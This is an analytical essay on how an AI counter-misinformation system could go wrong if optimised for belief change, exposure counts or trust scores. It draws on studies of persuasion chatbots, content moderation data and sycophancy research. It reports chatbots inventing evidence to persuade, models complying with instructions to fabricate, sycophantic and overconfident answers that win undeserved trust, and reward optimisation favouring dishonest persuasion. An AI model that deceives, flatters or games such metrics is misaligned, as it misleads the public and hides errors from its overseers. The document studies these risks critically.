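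One part of the study closely resembled the chatbot the agency imagined. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each reply would change a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the largest predicted effect. With open-source models, this made conversations 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The loss of accuracy was small, but choosing among a dozen replies optimizes for persuasion much less strongly than training a model directly on the reward.

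Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive options. The chatbot would make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and 30% of them would be inaccurate. The study average was 5.6 claims, with 16% inaccurate. Each conversation would therefore contain between six and seven inaccurate claims instead of about one.

LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between persuasion and accuracy, but the experiments don't show that a chatbot has to lie to persuade. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the whole study, inaccurate claims had no detectable link with persuasion once the researchers allowed for the total number of claims. People seem to respond to how much information they receive, and a model that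 produces more of it tends to get more of it wrong.

If so, an operator could remove the false claims and lose little persuasive power. An older experiment suggests otherwise, at least for news headlines. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), people who read deceptive AI explanations rated headlines about 14 percentage points less accurately than people who received no feedback. They believed false headlines more and true ones less. Neither experiment settles the question for debunking, because the newer one was mostly about political opinions, such as views on public-sector pay, and the older one tested lies supporting false conclusions.

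### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report four experiments in which 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory, and participants rated their belief again. An automated fact-checker judged about nine in ten of the theories false.

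The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o. In the first two, the instructions allowed the chatbot to lie. In the third, they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Fall in belief when it argued against the theory | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory | False claims when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
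| Safeguards removed | 12.1 points | 13.6 points | 11.8% | 26.5% |
| Standard | 12.9 points | 11.9 points | 4.5% | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 11.0 points | 4.6 points | 4.0% | 5.9% |

When allowed to lie, the chatbot changed average belief about as much by arguing for the theories as by debunking them, and people's trust in AI rose even after the chatbot had misled them. But debunking was more likely to produce large changes. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguments for the theories moved 7% that far.

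The debunker without safeguards made about three times as many false claims as the one told to be accurate. Yet the two lowered belief by similar amounts, and the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The accuracy instruction had a much greater effect on a chatbot that was supposed to promote a conspiracy theory. In about 15% of those conversations, the chatbot failed to argue for the theory, and often began arguing against it while setting out the facts. Belief in these cases fell by 14 points. Even when the chatbot did argue for the theory, it was less persuasive than without the instruction.

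It could still mislead people with accurate statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, much as the *Chicago Tribune* headline about the doctor's death did. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theories rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. Checking each claim separately would miss this technique, which a debunking chatbot could also use.

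The fourth experiment tested newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly complied. They moved belief by 16 to 25 points in whichever direction they argued, and between 41% and 89% of their claims for the theories were false. GPT-5.2 usually refused to promote a theory or argued against it, so belief fell by 14 points when the model was told to raise it. Developers can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions.

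Debunking also changed what people were willing to post more than arguing for the theory did. After debunking, the proportion of people willing to share a message supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points. After a conversation in which one of the three compliant models argued for the theory, it rose by only 4 to 9 points. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, where being wrong can damage their reputation.

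Corrections worked well too. At the end of the first experiment, the researchers told people that the chatbot had misled them, then used a second conversation to rebut its false claims. Belief in the theory dropped by 19 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But these people heard the correction immediately, from the organisation that had arranged the deception, whereas someone misled by the agency's chatbot might never hear one.

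### When there are few facts to use

Old conspiracy theories are easier to debunk because a chatbot can draw on years of investigation. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested whether a chatbot could reduce belief in theories only days old. One experiment followed the attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 and had 472 participants who held a conspiratorial view of it. The other followed the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 and had 1,042.

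A conversation with the chatbot lowered people's belief in their own theories by about 7 points in both experiments, compared with a chat about cats and dogs. It also lowered belief by about 6 points more than a list of 15 checked facts did, so something about the conversation was persuasive beyond the facts themselves.

Almost nothing was publicly known about Trump's attacker. The chatbot spent less time on evidence and reasoning than it had in earlier conversations about classic theories, and more time urging patience, asking people what evidence would change their minds, and recommending credible sources. These are honest and suitable ways to argue when nobody yet knows the answer.

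More was known about Kirk's killer, and in that case the chatbot used evidence about as much as it did for older theories. It also put more emphasis on the harm that conspiracy theories do, for instance to victims' families. That harm may be a good reason to be careful about what one says in public, but it has no bearing on whether a theory is true. A chatbot rewarded for changing beliefs would get the same reward for appealing to this harm as for presenting evidence, if both changed beliefs equally.

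In 34 conversations after Kirk's death, the chatbot wrongly told people that nobody had murdered him, probably because the killing happened after its training data ended. Leaving these conversations out made no substantial difference to the main results. But anyone who accepted the chatbot's claim would have had to give up every theory about who was behind the murder, and that would have counted as a success on the belief score.

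### How much honesty costs

The experiments with people suggest that an agency could require accuracy and lose little persuasive effect. Honest debunking worked about as well as dishonest debunking, and false claims did not make political messages measurably more persuasive. A chatbot could lower belief in conspiracy theories even days after an assassination, before there was a body of established evidence to draw on.

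The courtroom experiment suggests that a system trained only on belief change would make things up, even though an honest chatbot might persuade nearly as well. The reward doesn't depend on honesty, and training favours whatever gives even a slightly higher score. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest this, since choosing the most persuasive replies lowered accuracy even though falsehood itself didn't seem to persuade anyone.

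Meeting the target honestly probably also becomes harder as the system succeeds. The people in the conspiracy experiments that compared honest and dishonest chatbots were unsure of their theories, with an average belief of about 55 out of 100. Once an agency's chatbot had won over the people whom good evidence can persuade, the remaining believers would be more like the stubborn judge, who was the one the trained prosecutors invented the most for.

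None of these experiments trained a debunking chatbot on belief change and then counted the false claims it made to committed believers. That would be the best test of the danger. Until someone runs it, the safest assumption is that honest arguments can do a lot to change minds about well-documented falsehoods, but that a system rewarded only for belief change will also use dishonest ones.

### False reasons for true beliefs

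If the flagged claims really are false, talking people out of them by any means may seem harmless. Someone who stops believing that a vaccine killed 10,000 people is right about that, whatever changed their mind.

But the invented arguments are false claims too. In the first conspiracy experiment, the chatbot made about 13 relevant factual claims per conversation, and 11.8% of its debunking claims were false. So each person was given an average of about one and a half false statements while their belief in one conspiracy theory fell by 12 points. Some of those statements could affect other decisions. If a chatbot invents a trial showing that a vaccine has no side effects, a patient might ignore a real side effect. The invented trial isn't on the agency's list, so the agency's survey wouldn't measure belief in it.

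A belief that rests on an invented fact is also easy to overturn. Suppose the chatbot's invented confession persuades someone to abandon the vaccine rumour, and a friend later shows that nobody ever confessed. The person no longer has that reason to reject the rumour, and now has reason to think that officials lie about vaccines. When Costello and colleagues revealed that a chatbot had misled people in favour of a conspiracy theory, belief fell below its starting level. Exposing a dishonest debunker could likewise push belief above where it started. In the fourth experiment, the benefits of debunking survived when researchers corrected the chatbot's false claims, but a critic who wanted to revive the theory would present the same lies very differently.

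The agency's later corrections would probably be less effective too. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports a survey experiment with 2,144 Americans, in which ChatGPT was less able to correct people's misconceptions about economic policy when they saw it as politically biased. The experiment concerned bias, but proof that a government chatbot had invented evidence would presumably be at least as damaging. People would then have good reason to ignore the agency's honest messages about the next epidemic.

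Coercion causes a different problem by giving people a conclusion without reasons for it. Someone who gives in to repeated pressure has learned nothing that would help them judge the next claim or explain to a neighbour why this one is false. The agency wanted people to be able to find and correct errors for themselves, but pressure works by getting them to stop trying.

Dishonest persuasion would also hide the agency's own mistakes. Suppose that 5 of the 100 claims on its list are true. In the conspiracy experiments, a chatbot that had to be accurate moved belief by 11 points when it argued against the theories, which were mostly false, but by less than 5 when it argued for them. When the chatbot was allowed to lie, it did about equally well in both directions. An honest system would probably have similar trouble talking people out of the five true claims, and its weaker results on them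 would give the agency a reason to recheck them. With a dishonest system, the agency would see belief in all 100 claims fall and couldn't tell from the results which five it had got wrong.

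## Exposure counts and the suppression of legitimate dissent

An agency that has put five true claims on its list of misinformation may still discover the mistake, as long as people who know better can say so in public. A system judged on how many people see the flagged claims can take away that chance without persuading anyone, by hiding those claims and the posts of anyone who argues that one of them is true.

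The exposure count is usually a ratio, which platforms call prevalence:

exposure count = views of misinformation / all views

### Who reports it

Facebook (2019) explained prevalence by comparing it with air quality. Regulators measure what share of the air is nitrogen dioxide, and the company measures what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. Facebook gave four reasons why people might see harmful content, and all four were failures to remove it quickly enough or at all. Wrongful removal was not among them, since it doesn't expose anyone to harmful content. The comparison with air doesn't account for this kind of mistake, because a removed post, unlike nitrogen dioxide, may be something a person wanted to keep available to read.

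Meta now publishes its figures twice a year. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), nudity fell from 0.10–0.11% of Facebook views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026, after the company used language models to close gaps in enforcement. Violent and graphic content rose to 0.20–0.21%, which Meta attributes to world events. Neither figure concerns misinformation.

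For that, the fullest recent numbers are the European Union's indicators for disinformation. For each platform, the consortium led by Science Feedback calculates:

misinformation / (misinformation + credible posts + unverifiable posts)

The last category is mostly opinion. TikTok's figure rose from about 20% in the spring to 25% in October 2025, and YouTube's rose from about 8.5% to 12%. Facebook stayed near 15%, X near 11% and Instagram near 8%.

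These indicators now have some legal weight. In 2025 the EU brought its Code of Conduct on Disinformation, a set of commitments that platforms helped to write, into the framework of the Digital Services Act. Since 1 July of that year, the code has been a benchmark for judging whether large platforms comply with the act. Science Feedback wants regulators to use the indicators for enforcement. A company that expected a penalty for high prevalence would have a strong reason to lower it.

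The European formula excludes posts that have disappeared by the time fact-checkers look at them, as well as humour and satire, which the fact-checkers class as irrelevant. Both exclusions are sensible for estimating how much misinformation people encounter, but they mean a platform could delete every satirical post about vaccines without changing the expected figure.

### Why removal is the cheapest improvement

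Removing posts lowers a platform's count immediately, and once the company has built a classifier, each further removal adds almost no expense. Attracting more accurate posts could also lower the count, but that is slow and depends on other people. If the platform instead replies to a false post, each view of that post still counts, however good the reply.

Suppose a platform has one million views, and 1% of them are views of misinformation. A cautious filter catches 90% of the misinformation and wrongly removes 2% of legitimate views. An aggressive filter catches 98% and wrongly removes 10%.

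| | No filter | Cautious filter | Aggressive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| False views remaining | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Legitimate views removed | 0 | 19,800 | 99,000 |
| Exposure count | 1% | 0.10% | 0.02% |
| Share of removed views that were false | – | 31% | 9% |

The aggressive filter stops 800 more false views but also removes 79,200 more legitimate ones, or 99 for each additional false view it stops. Measured by the exposure count, this is nearly a fivefold improvement.

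The count penalizes wrongful removal only slightly. Losing legitimate views shrinks the total, so the remaining false views make up a slightly larger share of it. If the aggressive filter had made no more mistakes than the cautious one, it would have scored about 0.021% instead of 0.022%. Removing more posts improves the score as long as the filter does better than random deletion, meaning that it removes a larger share of the remaining false views than of the remaining legitimate ones. Here the shares are 80% and 8%.

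Platforms have some financial reason for restraint, because they sell advertising against views and wouldn't want to lose a tenth of them. But people who can't see one post usually look at another, so removing a small group's posts costs a platform very little. A government body would not have even that reason for restraint, and Britain, Poland and Austria are among the countries setting up or planning bodies to counter disinformation, according to EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026).

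### Why the mistakes fall on dissent

A classifier tends to make its mistakes on posts that resemble flagged claims. A doctor who explains why a vaccine did not kill 10,000 people uses many of the same words as someone who believes it did, and so does a journalist quoting a politician who made the claim, or a comedian mocking it. Older moderation software sometimes struggled with satire and with changes in everyday language, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*. If wrongful removals were random, every subject would lose a few posts and the public could still find most arguments.

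Automation can also multiply a single error. Rosen (2020), Facebook's head of integrity, reported in *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* that the company put warnings on about 40 million posts about COVID-19 in March 2020, based on about 4,000 articles by fact-checkers. That is about 10,000 posts per article, because software searched for copies of each debunked story. This is efficient when the article is right and the match is close, but if the article is wrong, or the software matches a rebuttal to the story it rebuts, the software puts warnings on the posts of people who did nothing wrong.

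A minority scientific view may also be one of the flagged claims. Fact-checkers have to label claims using the evidence available at the time, and later evidence sometimes shows that the label was wrong. Suppose researchers would need a year of public argument to show that the five true claims on the agency's list are true. A classifier that followed the list perfectly would remove every post making those claims, including posts that presented the new evidence. A less accurate classifier would miss some of these posts, so improving its accuracy would make the problem worse.

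A broader count puts more legitimate speech at risk. Science Feedback reports the prevalence of "problematic" content, which includes misinformation, abusive posts and "borderline" posts that feed a misleading narrative without necessarily containing a falsehood. On TikTok, the total came to 43%. The published example of a borderline post insinuates that Jewish and Ukrainian people secretly control the Polish government, and few people would defend it as useful dissent. But some judges might also classify an accurate report of a vaccine's side effects as borderline.

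In March 2021, Facebook told the White House by email that it was limiting the spread of posts that discouraged vaccination but contained no misinformation it could act on. It described these posts as "often-true content". The email appears in *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024), a report by the Republican staff of the House Judiciary Committee.

### The rule about the origin of COVID-19

On 8 February 2021, Facebook added "COVID-19 is man-made or manufactured" to the claims it would remove from Facebook and Instagram. The same update added the claims that vaccines are toxic and that they cause autism. The company said it had consulted the World Health Organization (WHO) and other health bodies, called the claims "debunked" and began enforcing the rule immediately. It could also remove groups and accounts that repeatedly shared such claims.

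"Debunked" was too strong for what anyone knew about the virus's origin. Four days later, the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that all hypotheses remained open and needed further study, according to Euronews' *All hypotheses still on the table over COVID-19's origins, WHO chief says* (2021). A WHO team visiting China had by then called a laboratory leak very unlikely. When the team's findings came out on 30 March, Tedros said that its assessment of a leak had not been extensive enough and that the hypothesis still required investigation, although the team considered it the least likely, according to UN News' *COVID-19 origins report inconclusive* (2021).

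*Investigate the origins of COVID-19* (Bloom, Chan and colleagues, 2021), signed by eighteen scientists, publicly called for an inquiry on 14 May. Facebook dropped the rule on 26 May, after 107 days, citing "ongoing investigations" and advice from public health experts. But Tedros had been asking for more investigations since the week the rule began.

The rule's wording conflated two ideas that scientists were starting to separate. Someone might have engineered the virus, or a natural virus might have escaped by accident from a laboratory studying it. *Man-made* describes only the engineered virus. According to *Can Science Help Resolve the Controversy*, a 2021 article, a laboratory origin seemed close to a conspiracy theory in mid-2020, mainly because people associated it with deliberate engineering. Scientists became more open to it once the discussion turned to a possible safety lapse.

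An internal Facebook email quoted by the House Judiciary Committee describes the removed material as the "Wuhan lab leak theory". If moderators applied the rule that broadly, they were deleting posts about a hypothesis that the head of the WHO had publicly called open. This could easily happen because posts about either idea mention a virus, a laboratory and Wuhan. Facebook didn't announce how many posts of each kind it removed.

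Where the virus came from is a separate question, and the evidence on it has grown since 2021. Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026), an NPR report, describes most virologists who study pandemic origins as favouring an animal origin. American intelligence agencies are much more divided, and some favour an accidental leak with low to moderate confidence. The earliest known cases clustered around a market in Wuhan, and a 2024 study placed the virus and animals that can catch it in the same part of that market. A WHO advisory panel also considers spillover from animals the best-supported hypothesis, but WHO (2025) reported that the panel never received much of the information it needed to evaluate every possibility.

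Proof of an animal origin would not justify the rule, because Facebook would still have removed posts about an open question on the ground that it was already settled. Proof of a leak would make the mistake look more harmful, but the decision of February 2021 would be no less reasonable than it was on the evidence then available. People can want a question investigated without being committed to the unpopular answer, and the investigation may support the popular one. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist, was one of the eighteen scientists who signed the May letter, and he later worked on the studies that pointed to the market.

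Politics was involved in this case, so the system didn't fail entirely on its own. In July 2021 Nick Clegg, then a senior Facebook executive, asked colleagues why the company had removed the man-made claim. A colleague replied that the administration "and others" had pressed the company to do more, that the removal was "part of the 'more' package", and that "We shouldn't have done it." The House Judiciary Committee, a partisan source, presents the emails as proof of government coercion. A reader might want to see the full correspondence before accepting that conclusion, but the quoted emails are hard to explain if pressure played no part.

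Even by the committee's account, the White House mainly wanted Facebook to act on vaccine posts. Facebook didn't know what would satisfy the administration, so it removed more than the administration seems to have cared about. None of the quoted emails shows anyone trying to silence virologists. By late February, White House staff were also asking how common each false claim was and how much of it Facebook had removed. These questions came too late to explain the origin rule, but a company that has to answer them every month has a reason to keep its list of removable claims long.

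By June, Facebook's staff were calling the episode "a bad outcome". They planned to stop removing claims that fact-checkers had repeatedly rated false, and instead to limit their spread and attach information to them. A post treated this way reaches fewer people, but a scientist or journalist who looks for it can still find it and dispute it.

### How often moderation gets it wrong

Meta removed millions of posts a day in December 2024, and one or two in ten of those removals may have been mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). That estimate excludes Meta's actions against large spam attacks.

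In January 2025 Meta changed its policy. It kept searching automatically for illegal and severe violations, but would rely more on user reports before acting on lesser ones. It switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, required more confidence before removing a post, and in some cases added more layers of review. EFF (2025), a digital-rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automated flagging had caused many errors. It cited reports that some of these errors had led to heavy censorship of LGBTQ+ content, and hoped that Meta would loosen its rules for everyone, not just for contested American politics.

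By the end of March 2025, Meta had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reports a reduction of more than 75% on a weekly basis. The prevalence of violating content hardly changed in most categories. In the table of filters, Meta had moved from the aggressive column towards the cautious one, and it found that many of the removals it stopped making had done little to reduce the exposure count.

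After the change, violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to about 0.09%, and Meta attributes part of this increase to its effort to make fewer mistakes. Meta did all the measuring itself, had no control group, and published figures that can't show what happened to misinformation. Science Feedback's estimate for Facebook was steady during 2025, but it covers four European countries, and Meta (2026) says in its report under the EU code that it is still evaluating how far the January changes should apply.

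In December 2025 Meta began publishing its precision, which *Precision* (2025) defines as the share of removed content that broke the rules. *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave figures of more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. By the middle of 2026 they were about 91% and 92%, a modest gain over the 80–90% implied for December 2024. If mistakes did fall by 75%, much of the fall probably came from removing fewer posts. The comparison is loose, though, because the 75% figure covers only the United States and the precision figures are global.

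Meta also calculated that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Both filters in the table are far worse, at 2% and 10%, so the table exaggerates the problem for an average post. The number of mistakes could still be large, since 0.1% of 100 billion posts is 100 million. They may also be concentrated in posts on disputed subjects. If those posts made up 1% of the total and included every wrongful removal, an overall rate of 0.1% would mean that one in ten of them was wrongly removed. That is the extreme case, and no one can tell from a global average how close the actual rate is to it.

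Precision has a more basic limitation. Reviewers judge each removal against the company's own policy, so high precision shows that the company follows its rules consistently, but the rules may be wrong. Had Meta published the figure in 2021, deleting a post that called the virus man-made would have counted as correct on 25 May and as a mistake on 27 May.

Appeals have the same limitation, since the reviewer asks whether the post broke the rule. In early 2025, fewer people appealed and Meta restored fewer posts. Fewer mistakes could explain this, but removing fewer posts would have lowered both numbers anyway. An appeal can also succeed too late, because a post about this week's news has lost most of its audience if it is restored next week.

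Self-censorship is even harder to measure, because a post that nobody writes leaves no record. The February 2021 rules gave people reasons to hold back. They could lose an account or a group for repeated violations, and Facebook temporarily required an administrator to approve every post in some groups with past violators. But most of the vaccine-sceptical groups on Twitter became more active than expected under its "five strikes" rule, so penalties evidently don't silence the most committed. They seem more likely to deter someone like a doctor who has a specific objection but also has patients, a professional reputation and little desire to argue. This is a guess, but if it is right, penalties would discourage some of the better-informed critics while the louder ones kept posting.

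### What better AI changes

The trade-off in the table depends on how good the filter is, and filters are improving. In Meta's internal tests, language models made 13% fewer errors on average than the company's existing methods and found 10% more violations, according to heise online, citing the *Financial Times*. A model that can recognize sarcasm and tell a quotation from an endorsement should make fewer mistakes about satirists and people rebutting a claim, but it would not help someone whose true claim is on the list.

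Automated mistakes can also spread quickly. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes a late-2025 bug that more than doubled wrongful removals for a very brief period. The same report says that Meta is starting to use AI to help measure prevalence as well as enforce its rules. If similar models do both jobs, they may make the same mistakes. A false post that the enforcement model misclassifies as harmless would stay up, and the measurement model might then label it harmless in the sample, so the count would improve even though people saw no less misinformation.

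Even when people do the labelling, the way they do it affects the prevalence figure. In the third quarter of 2025, the measured prevalence of nudity, violence and bullying on Facebook rose, largely because Meta had changed how it trained its reviewers and organised their work. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says that people will continue to write the policies and evaluate the AI systems. How much protection this gives depends on whether those people regularly label a random sample without seeing how the model classified it.

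### The case for removing posts quickly

In early 2020, Facebook removed posts claiming that drinking bleach cures COVID-19. A person who believed one could be badly hurt before any correction arrived, and removing the posts did not hinder any scientific debate. Much of what fact-checkers find is more like these posts than like the argument over the virus's origin. About 43% of the misinformation in Science Feedback's October 2025 sample was about health, and the most common narrative was that diet or folk remedies can treat major diseases. One such claim was that essential oils have been proven to cure cancer. Some videos presented AI-generated figures as doctors, and only 16.5% of the AI-made misinformation carried a visible label.

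Defenders of removal can also object that the table gives all views equal weight. The aggressive filter does more good than harm if one false view is more than 99 times as harmful as the loss of one legitimate view. That seems plausible for a post recommending bleach. The table's figures also depend on misinformation being rare. If it made up 25% of views, as in Science Feedback's TikTok sample, moving to the aggressive filter would stop 20,000 more false views and remove 60,000 more legitimate ones. That is three legitimate views lost for each false view stopped, down from 99, and many people would accept that ratio for dangerous medical advice.

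Leaving false posts up also harms people, including some who never see them. Science Feedback recorded the false claim that most migrants coming to Spain are criminals. A migrant whose neighbours believe this may suffer for it without opening the app, and may hesitate to speak in public. Counting only wrongful removals would miss this loss of speech, just as counting only exposure misses the speech lost to wrongful removals.

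These are good reasons to remove some posts, but how well they apply depends on the claim. Experts already agreed that bleach is poisonous, and someone who believed otherwise might drink it within the hour. The origin of the virus was still unsettled, and it is hard to name an urgent physical harm that 107 days of deletion prevented. Facebook was also already using a milder tool, warning labels, at scale. Rosen reported that when people saw a label in March 2020, 95% of the time they did not go on to view the post. That figure comes from the company and had no comparison group, so it may overstate what the labels achieved. But a label still lets curious readers open the post, and Facebook can remove the label if the fact-checkers turn out to be wrong.

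## Trust scores and the narrowing of opinion

A warning label helps only if readers trust whoever wrote it, so the agency might ask its system to raise trust in reliable sources. The agency could measure progress by polling people on how much they trust the health ministry, the newspapers or its own chatbot, or by tracking the average grade that a rating organization gives the outlets they read. Neither number measures whether people's beliefs are accurate, and a system can raise either one without making anyone better informed.

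### Winning trust without being more accurate

The easiest way to earn a person's trust may be to agree with them. AI researchers call this habit sycophancy, and Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, measured how it affects a chatbot's answers and what users think of it. They tested GPT-5.4-mini with instructions to put accuracy before agreement, to be mildly agreeable, or to be strongly agreeable, and also with no special instructions as a baseline. All four versions answered 53% to 54% of questions correctly on a general-knowledge test.

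The differences appeared when a simulated user kept pushing for another answer. The accuracy-first version finished with 81.9% of its answers right, the baseline with 59.6% and the most agreeable version with 8.7%. In a separate experiment, 200 Americans each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. The average trust rating was 3.73 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.26 for the baseline. An agency that chose its chatbot by polling users would have picked the baseline, which switched from right to wrong answers far more often under pressure.

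Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and trust in different tasks, so nobody in this experiment knowingly preferred a wrong answer. They also can't tell whether people disliked the disagreement itself or the chatbot's tone. If it was the tone, a more tactful chatbot might be both accurate and trusted.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring trust and harm together. In the study, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either tended to take their side or didn't. Those whose chatbot took their side were afterwards more convinced that they had been right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more, rated its answers about 9% higher and were more inclined to use it again.

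In *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026), people rated replies to personal and workplace conflicts. The replies ranged from critical to extremely flattering. Ratings rose as the replies went from critical to neutral or mildly supportive, then fell when the flattery became heavy. A system optimized for trust would therefore probably settle on mild flattery, which is harder for an auditor to notice than heavy flattery.

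A system scored on trust could also sound more certain. The models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reported 88% confidence on average but were right 79% of the time. The paper suggests that training on users' feedback could widen this gap if users prefer assured answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) reports that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

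A chatbot can also deceive people without lowering their trust in AI. In the first of the conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello and colleagues, people rated their trust in AI from 1 to 7 before and after the conversation. Trust rose by 0.52 points among people the chatbot had misled and by 0.37 points among people whose theory it had debunked. People also found the misleading chatbot more informative and less adversarial, perhaps because it supported a theory they already half believed.

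The difference of 0.15 points is small, and the team had not planned the comparison. A second experiment found a similar difference that could more easily have been due to chance. When the team pooled all four experiments and kept only the conversations in which the chatbot followed its instructions, trust was slightly higher after debunking, so it is unclear which kind of conversation leads to more trust. But trust rose in both groups of the first experiment, so an agency watching only that number could not have told that one of the chatbots was lying.

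People can overcome these effects if they find out whether the AI was right. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues showed 5,151 people chatbot answers with various signs of confidence or lists of sources. These additions had a small effect on people's impressions, which disappeared once people learned whether the answer was correct. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), many people learned to discount an overconfident AI over 50 rounds of feedback.

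People often get feedback of this kind in gardening or arithmetic, but someone who asks whether a vaccine causes a rare illness may never learn the answer from experience. A counter-influence system can therefore gain undeserved trust especially easily on the questions that matter most for its purpose.

### What an outlet's grade leaves out

The other trust score depends on the publisher's conduct, so publishers can't raise it by flattering readers. NewsGuard, the company behind the Reality Gap Index, also uses trained journalists to grade news sites on nine criteria. *Friends as Sensors* (2026), which uses these grades to study Twitter, notes that they measure a source's credibility, not the accuracy of any particular article.

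There is a good case for such grades. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they generally agreed closely. *Friends as Sensors* reports that NewsGuard's grades are stable over time, and that source ratings in general track the judgments of professional fact-checkers. Grading a few thousand outlets also takes far less work than checking millions of articles.

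But an outlet's grade is an average, so it can't show whether a particular article is accurate. Suppose well-rated outlets publish 1,000 reports on a subject, of which 50 are wrong, and unrated outlets publish 100, of which 40 are wrong. If the system shows people only the well-rated outlets, the share of false reports falls from about 8% to 5%. But it also hides 60 true reports and still shows 50 of the 90 false ones. The average grade of what people read would be excellent, and raising it further would not remove those 50 false reports.

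Researchers at Rutgers University labelled 1,000 articles individually and compared those labels with ones based only on the source. The two sets matched 51% of the time, according to the university's *Rutgers Researchers Find Flaws in Using Source Reputation*, and one of the researchers likened source labels to flipping a coin. That figure must depend heavily on which articles the team chose, and it is hard to reconcile with the evidence that source ratings track fact-checkers' judgments. The findings could both be true if ratings separate good outlets from bad ones on average but are little help in judging a disputed article.

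*Different Spirals of Sameness* (2019), a study of how news sites copy one another, discusses a disputed *Guardian* article that reported meetings between Paul Manafort, Donald Trump's former campaign chairman, and Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks. Other reputable outlets criticised the article for relying on anonymous sources and giving no verifiable details. Conspiracy sites such as Natural News attacked it too, and the study concludes that their criticism seemed justified on this occasion. A system that ranked articles by their source's trust score would have promoted the story and buried some of the objections to it. That doesn't make Natural News a good source, since a site that regularly accuses the mainstream press of lying will sometimes be right.

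Well-rated outlets also publish true stories that mislead. In *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news*, Goel, Green and colleagues studied articles shared by a panel of more than 1.6 million American Twitter users between 2018 and 2021. They looked for articles from reliable outlets that were especially popular with people who also shared fake news. These articles were more likely than others from the same outlets to contain storylines found in misinformation.

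One example was a *Washington Post* headline saying that vaccinated people now made up a majority of COVID deaths. This was true, but it didn't mean that the vaccine had failed. If 80% of people have had a vaccine that cuts the risk of death by 70%, the vaccinated will account for about 55% of deaths because there are so many of them. The *Post* later changed the headline. Nobody could have spotted the problem from the newspaper's rating, so van der Linden and colleagues recommend using judgments about sources and judgments about content to complement each other.

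An outlet could also raise its trust score by disclosing more about itself, even if its articles stayed as inaccurate as before. Goel and colleagues explain that regularly publishing false content is only one of several criteria behind NewsGuard's score, and that others concern transparency and journalistic standards. More openness would be welcome, but the agency would record it as a more trustworthy news supply.

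### How a shared set of sources could narrow opinion

The pressure towards uniform opinion comes mainly from source ratings. Flattery alone wouldn't make everyone think alike, since a chatbot that agrees with each user mostly leaves their views unchanged. In the policy discussions that Naveed and Fain organised, people moved further from the neutral point in about 28% of conversations with the baseline chatbot and 19% of those with the accuracy-first version.

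Suppose the agency tells its chatbot to answer only from outlets with top grades, and scores it on how closely people's beliefs match what those outlets report. Most people soon hear the same few accounts of any event. Smaller outlets lose readers, and some begin to repeat the leading version because a dissenting report could lower their grade. When survey respondents disagree with the top outlets, the agency counts them as misinformed, and the system singles them out for correction. Raters checking a doubtful report compare it with other well-rated outlets, many of which now rely on the same original story. The raters take the outlets' agreement as confirmation, so the top outlets keep their grades.

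Nobody has observed this whole sequence, but researchers have found some of its parts. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested how 12 language models choose between news sources. For each of 3,855 events in one test, the models chose from three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names but left the articles unchanged, the models' choices shifted noticeably. Telling the models not to favour any source made little difference.

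Models with strong preferences, even those built by different companies, also tended to rank the outlets in a similar order. A reader who consults a second chatbot may therefore get the same sources. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models faced with conflicting information generally ranked governments first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. They also preferred popular sources to obscure ones. These preferences are often sensible, but they would work against a doctor who was the first to notice a side effect.

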